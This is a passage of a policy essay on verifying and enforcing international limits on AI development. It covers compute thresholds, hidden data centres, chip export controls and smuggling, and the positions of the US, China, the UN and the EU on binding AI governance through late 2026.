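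Ansari suggests holding these devices to the IAEA's standard, under which tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find, even if it can't be prevented. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

### Hidden data centres

These devices monitor only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first at finding the rest.

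Satellites can usually identify a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. Such a centre draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's. A hundred chips and their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a tiny sample.

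Sales records also help show who owns AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out that a government could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips in one place.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit on training compute. An H100 running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would then need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶, where Stauffacher's binding rules would begin. Satellites could therefore do much of the policing for a limit of 10²⁶, but not for one of 10²⁴.

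Other countries may have only satellites, trade records and spying to monitor states outside an agreement. These can reveal a large data centre, but rarely what it is computing.

### Why compute limits get harder to check

Training methods keep improving, so developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. A limit on computing power that covers dangerous models today won't cover equally dangerous ones later unless governments lower it, and inspectors will then have to look for smaller clusters.

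Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. Models can also do better if they compute for longer before answering, and a limit on training doesn't restrict this.

Dispersed computing could also make an agreement harder to check. Large training runs have usually needed thousands of chips close together because the chips constantly exchange data. Newer methods need less communication, and Ansari reports that companies have used computers spread across continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Those models are small, and it isn't clear that the method can train frontier models. If it can, inspectors may have no single large site to find.

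Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that training would become cheaper and easier to disperse, and still concluded that states could verify rules for data centres. This is reassuring about declared chips, but they rely largely on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Tracking every new chip from the factory would help more, because a cheating state could then hide only chips made before the agreement, which would become more outdated each year.

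### Uranium and chips

People who want an IAEA for AI often compare chips with uranium.

| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at borders | Gives off radiation | Give off no radiation |
| Supply | Many countries have ore, but few can enrich it | One company makes almost all advanced processors |
| Dangerous amount | The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 | Falls as training methods improve |
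| Evidence of misuse | A sample shows how enriched it is | The same chip can do harmless or dangerous work |
| Use from abroad | Someone must have the material | Customers can rent chips in another country |
| Ageing | Lasts for hundreds of millions of years | Newer chips overtake them within years |
| Remote control | None | Makers could build in an off-switch |
| Finished product | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the files can copy a model |

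Chips are easier than uranium to control at the factory, but their misuse is much harder to prove. Possessing uranium enriched to 60% is itself grounds for suspicion, while possessing chips shows only that the owner has computing power. Inspectors would also have more sites to check. The IAEA inspects about 1,400 facilities, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres big enough to hold about 100 H100s.

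Timing also matters more for chips than for enriched uranium. If inspectors remove the uranium before a government builds a bomb, the government has to start again, but if they remove chips after it has trained a model, it still has the model, though it can run fewer copies.

### What a few states can withhold

A small group of states can withhold the equipment that a violator of an AI agreement needs, which both punishes the violator and limits what it can do. No small group has similar leverage over carbon, because many countries can burn their own coal. A climate club therefore has to punish polluters by taxing their trade in other goods.

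Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies supply advanced chips and the machines used to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Withholding chips may also cost the punisher less than most sanctions do, at least while demand exceeds supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new American restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

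### What American export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It did this without a treaty or an international ruling. The stated aim was to protect national security, especially by slowing China's military use of AI, but commercial advantage has also shaped the policy.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip roughly 18 months behind the company's best, with the US government taking 25% of the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) include a cap on shipments and protection of supply for American customers, but none concerns the safety of the AI that the buyers would build.

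The controls serve more to deny China chips than to bargain with it, since Washington hasn't offered to lift them in return for any safety rule. They are more clearly coercive toward third countries. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

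The controls have limited legal sales. According to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips that Nvidia and AMD had sought licences to sell to companies linked to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in. On 17 November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them.

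Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. That December, American prosecutors accused one network of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth. More recently, researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

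Those patterns don't prove smuggling, because Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. To limit these rentals, the November rule requires exporters to get a licence if a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.

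Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that their models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap might have been smaller without export controls, but nobody can say by how much, because American companies also started ahead and had more money.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States might not need international cooperation if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. A seven-month lead leaves little time for safety research, and the leader has to slow down to use any of that time.

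### Who could withhold chips from the United States?

Beijing has held back the H200s partly because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. A threat to withhold a product is weaker if the target's government is already turning it away. Chinese companies are less keen on self-reliance than Beijing is. Tencent's president said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

The leverage that comes from concentrated chipmaking may not last. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in making chips and another that its recent chips approach parity with Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's industry. Ansari roughly projects that chipmaking will stay concentrated until sometime between 2032 and 2036. On-chip meters and off-switches could take that long to become common.

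The suppliers that could help enforce a safety treaty could also keep other countries dependent on them. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, foreign governments worried mainly that Washington had a "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Off-switches inside chips would add to that worry. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. Countries that expect the United States to use safety as a pretext have good reason to build their own chips, and doing so would also weaken penalties imposed for real safety reasons.

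China also has leverage, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chips and data centres need, and has already restricted exports, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026). After the November rule, China promised countermeasures to protect its "national sovereignty". The rule didn't question China's legal status as a state, so China was using sovereignty as a moral claim to develop without obstruction.

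No country seems likely to withhold chips from the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, could in principle refuse to supply American companies, but both depend on the United States for protection, and their chip industries use American technology. China could hurt American companies by restricting rare earth exports, but it would have no obvious reason to use that power only to enforce a safety rule.

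Inspection could still help to restrain a superpower. In the earlier example, two states were deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system with a 3% chance of catastrophe. A state that deployed alone would gain 20 on average, but it would lose 5 if its rival noticed in time and deployed too. The rival would have good reason to do so, because it would lose less by racing than by standing by. Early detection could therefore deter both states without anyone cutting off their chips. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, however, each would still prefer a race to mutual restraint, so inspection wouldn't deter them.

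## What governments have accepted and refused on AI

By December 2026, no government had agreed to let an international body decide how powerful its AI systems may become. Governments had accepted weaker arrangements, such as yearly scientific reports, regular talks and a human rights treaty with no penalties. Some also regulate foreign AI companies or restrict foreign access to chips without asking for the other country's consent.

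### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly resolution of August 2025 requires the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise existing research on AI's benefits, risks and effects in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may report evidence that a type of system is dangerous but may not tell governments to ban it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments compare experiences. It ends with a summary by its chairs, and states don't sign anything. Neither may deal with military AI, inspect a company or penalise a state.

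In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. The panel can only advise, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what might come later. The UN's climate science panel, founded in 1988, was also advisory, and governments signed the first climate treaty four years later.

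### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already stated the American position at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. He said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", and he praised "the independence and sovereignty of nations". No international body had the legal power to take such control without American consent, so he was using sovereignty as a moral claim.

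The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. So the administration objected to international control over AI itself, not to checking whether other states keep their promises.

In September 2024, under President Biden, the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention requires its parties to make sure that public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security, and each party chooses how to deal with private companies. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and a party that breaks the rules faces no penalty. Five months later, under President Trump, the United States refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at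 a summit in Paris. Britain also refused, while about 60 countries, including China, signed.

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That same week, he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

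### China's organisation

China says it wants more international AI governance, and it has founded an institution for it. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). No G7 or EU country was among them, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The number of signatories has since grown to 38, and China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

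WAICO's Council can make decisions without the consent of every member state. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to meet, and it first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of those voting can decide. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 could hold a meeting, and 18 votes would be enough for a decision if all 26 voted.

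How much that matters depends on what the Council decides. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and guiding AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China's most concrete offer at the launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Neither the stated purpose nor the offer restrains Chinese developers.

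Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) links WAICO to the aim of making AI "an international public good", by which it means spreading AI's benefits. The public good that MIRI's treaty is meant to protect is the absence of a catastrophe. China could do much to spread AI's benefits by giving away models and training, but preventing a catastrophe would require it to accept limits, and the treaty's other signatories have no evident way to make it do so.

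### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have legal sovereignty over AI and may regulate it as they like, but they have much less control in practice because they rent computing power and models from foreign companies that could cut them off. They therefore often ask for access in international negotiations. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

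Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports a similar demand at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, an Iranian foreign ministry official, asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power and condemned unilateral coercive measures. Iran has its own reasons to complain about sanctions, but Togo, Tanzania and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement on the same day as Iran (Fudan University, 2026), and countries like these can want affordable AI without being in a dispute with nuclear inspectors.

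In other texts, governments cite sovereignty as a reason to be left alone. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include China, Russia and India, agreed to coordinate their AI rules "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" and to fund one another's projects voluntarily, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

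Richer middle powers also worry about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres). Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO, China's organisation, and both are among the countries for which the United States began requiring chip licences in November. Signing does not oblige either government to choose China, and it may be a way for them to avoid relying on either power.

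For these countries, the moral claim to sovereignty isn't necessarily an argument against international authority. If an American or Chinese system could cause a catastrophe in Tanzania, a binding limit on American and Chinese developers would protect Tanzania's independence. A rule that only the United States and China wrote would protect it less, because they could change the rule without asking Tanzania.

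### September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, warned the Security Council in a briefing that AI could put everyone at risk, the Associated Press reported. A briefing doesn't oblige any state to act. The Council could adopt a binding resolution, as it did on terrorist financing, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

The United States and China announced a small agreement of their own over the next three days. They had held a first exchange on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence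 (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and no other government is a party to it. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin), an opinion article, notes that the accord doesn't require companies to report safety problems to a regulator and sets no deadlines for reporting them.

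This also weakens the channel with China, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has more authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. OpenAI's four-week delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows how late a government can learn of an incident when the company decides when to report it.

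### What followed

Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries' AI dialogue would share testing methods while they continued to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected it to cover checks on advanced systems before release. China's public summary didn't list those checks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, who would staff the channel or which incidents they would report. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the EconoTimes article, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

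Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks contains the new commitment. The commitment also leaves "major" undefined, and neither country has offered the other a way to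 check compliance.

It isn't publicly clear whether the exchange due in November took place. The governments may have held it without announcing it, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

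### The EU's AI Act and foreign companies

The EU has gone furthest in binding foreign developers. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers some companies that sell nothing there, if people in the EU use what their systems produce. The strictest rules for general-purpose models presumptively apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

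An American company can therefore face penalties under a law that no American voted for. But the EU doesn't ask the American government to do anything, so this isn't coercion of the United States in the sense used here. OpenAI can comply whatever the American government's policy is, and it has the same duties as a French developer. The EU's carbon border charge puts more pressure on governments, because it rewards them for pricing carbon at home. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would put even more pressure on them, because even a careful company would lose its markets if its government didn't qualify for certification.

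The distinction between putting pressure on companies and putting pressure on governments is less clear when a country depends heavily on one exporter. If a single company earned a third of a small country's income, a threat to exclude that company from the European market would put pressure on the government too. The AI Act may also influence governments indirectly, because a company that already has to meet European rules has less reason to oppose similar rules at home.

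The law doesn't apply to military systems, and it mostly doesn't cover a model that a foreign company uses only internally and never offers in Europe. China also applies its rules on generative AI to foreign services offered to its public, and can have those services blocked if they don't comply.

### What governments say and what they do

In August 2025, a month before Kratsios praised the sovereignty of nations, Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. This was a clear case of coercion because he was pressing states to change their own laws, whereas the AI Act imposes requirements on companies.

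China objects to American chip controls on grounds of sovereignty and has used its own control of rare earths to pressure other countries. The two governments' statements about sovereignty are a poor guide to whether they will coerce others, but a much better guide to how they will respond to attempts to bind them.

### What a refusal is evidence of

These refusals are a serious obstacle to anyone who wants a treaty soon. An agency that needs American consent won't get it from an administration that voted against a panel of scientists. But the American position can change quickly. The United States signed a binding AI convention, then refused a non-binding declaration within five months, after a change of president. A serious accident could make it more willing to accept international agreements again.

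A government's refusal to accept a rule on AI doesn't settle whether it may be compelled to follow one. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, the European powers condemned the Atlantic slave trade, but Spain and Portugal wouldn't agree to end it at once. Their refusal limited what the other diplomats could get that year, but it had no bearing on whether Spain and Portugal were entitled to continue the trade.

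A government that rejects limits on AI may be hoping to free-ride, but it may also think the danger is tiny or expect its rival to cheat, so its motive can't be inferred from the refusal alone.

Still, the reasons a government gives for refusing can affect what others are justified in doing to it. If Togo turned down a safety treaty because it would cut the country off from affordable computing, Togo would be objecting to the terms, and by Stilz's standard that objection could be reasonable until somebody offered an alternative. Feasibility also affects which means are justified. A threat that is certain to fail and start a trade war does harm without achieving its aim, even if its target had no right to refuse.
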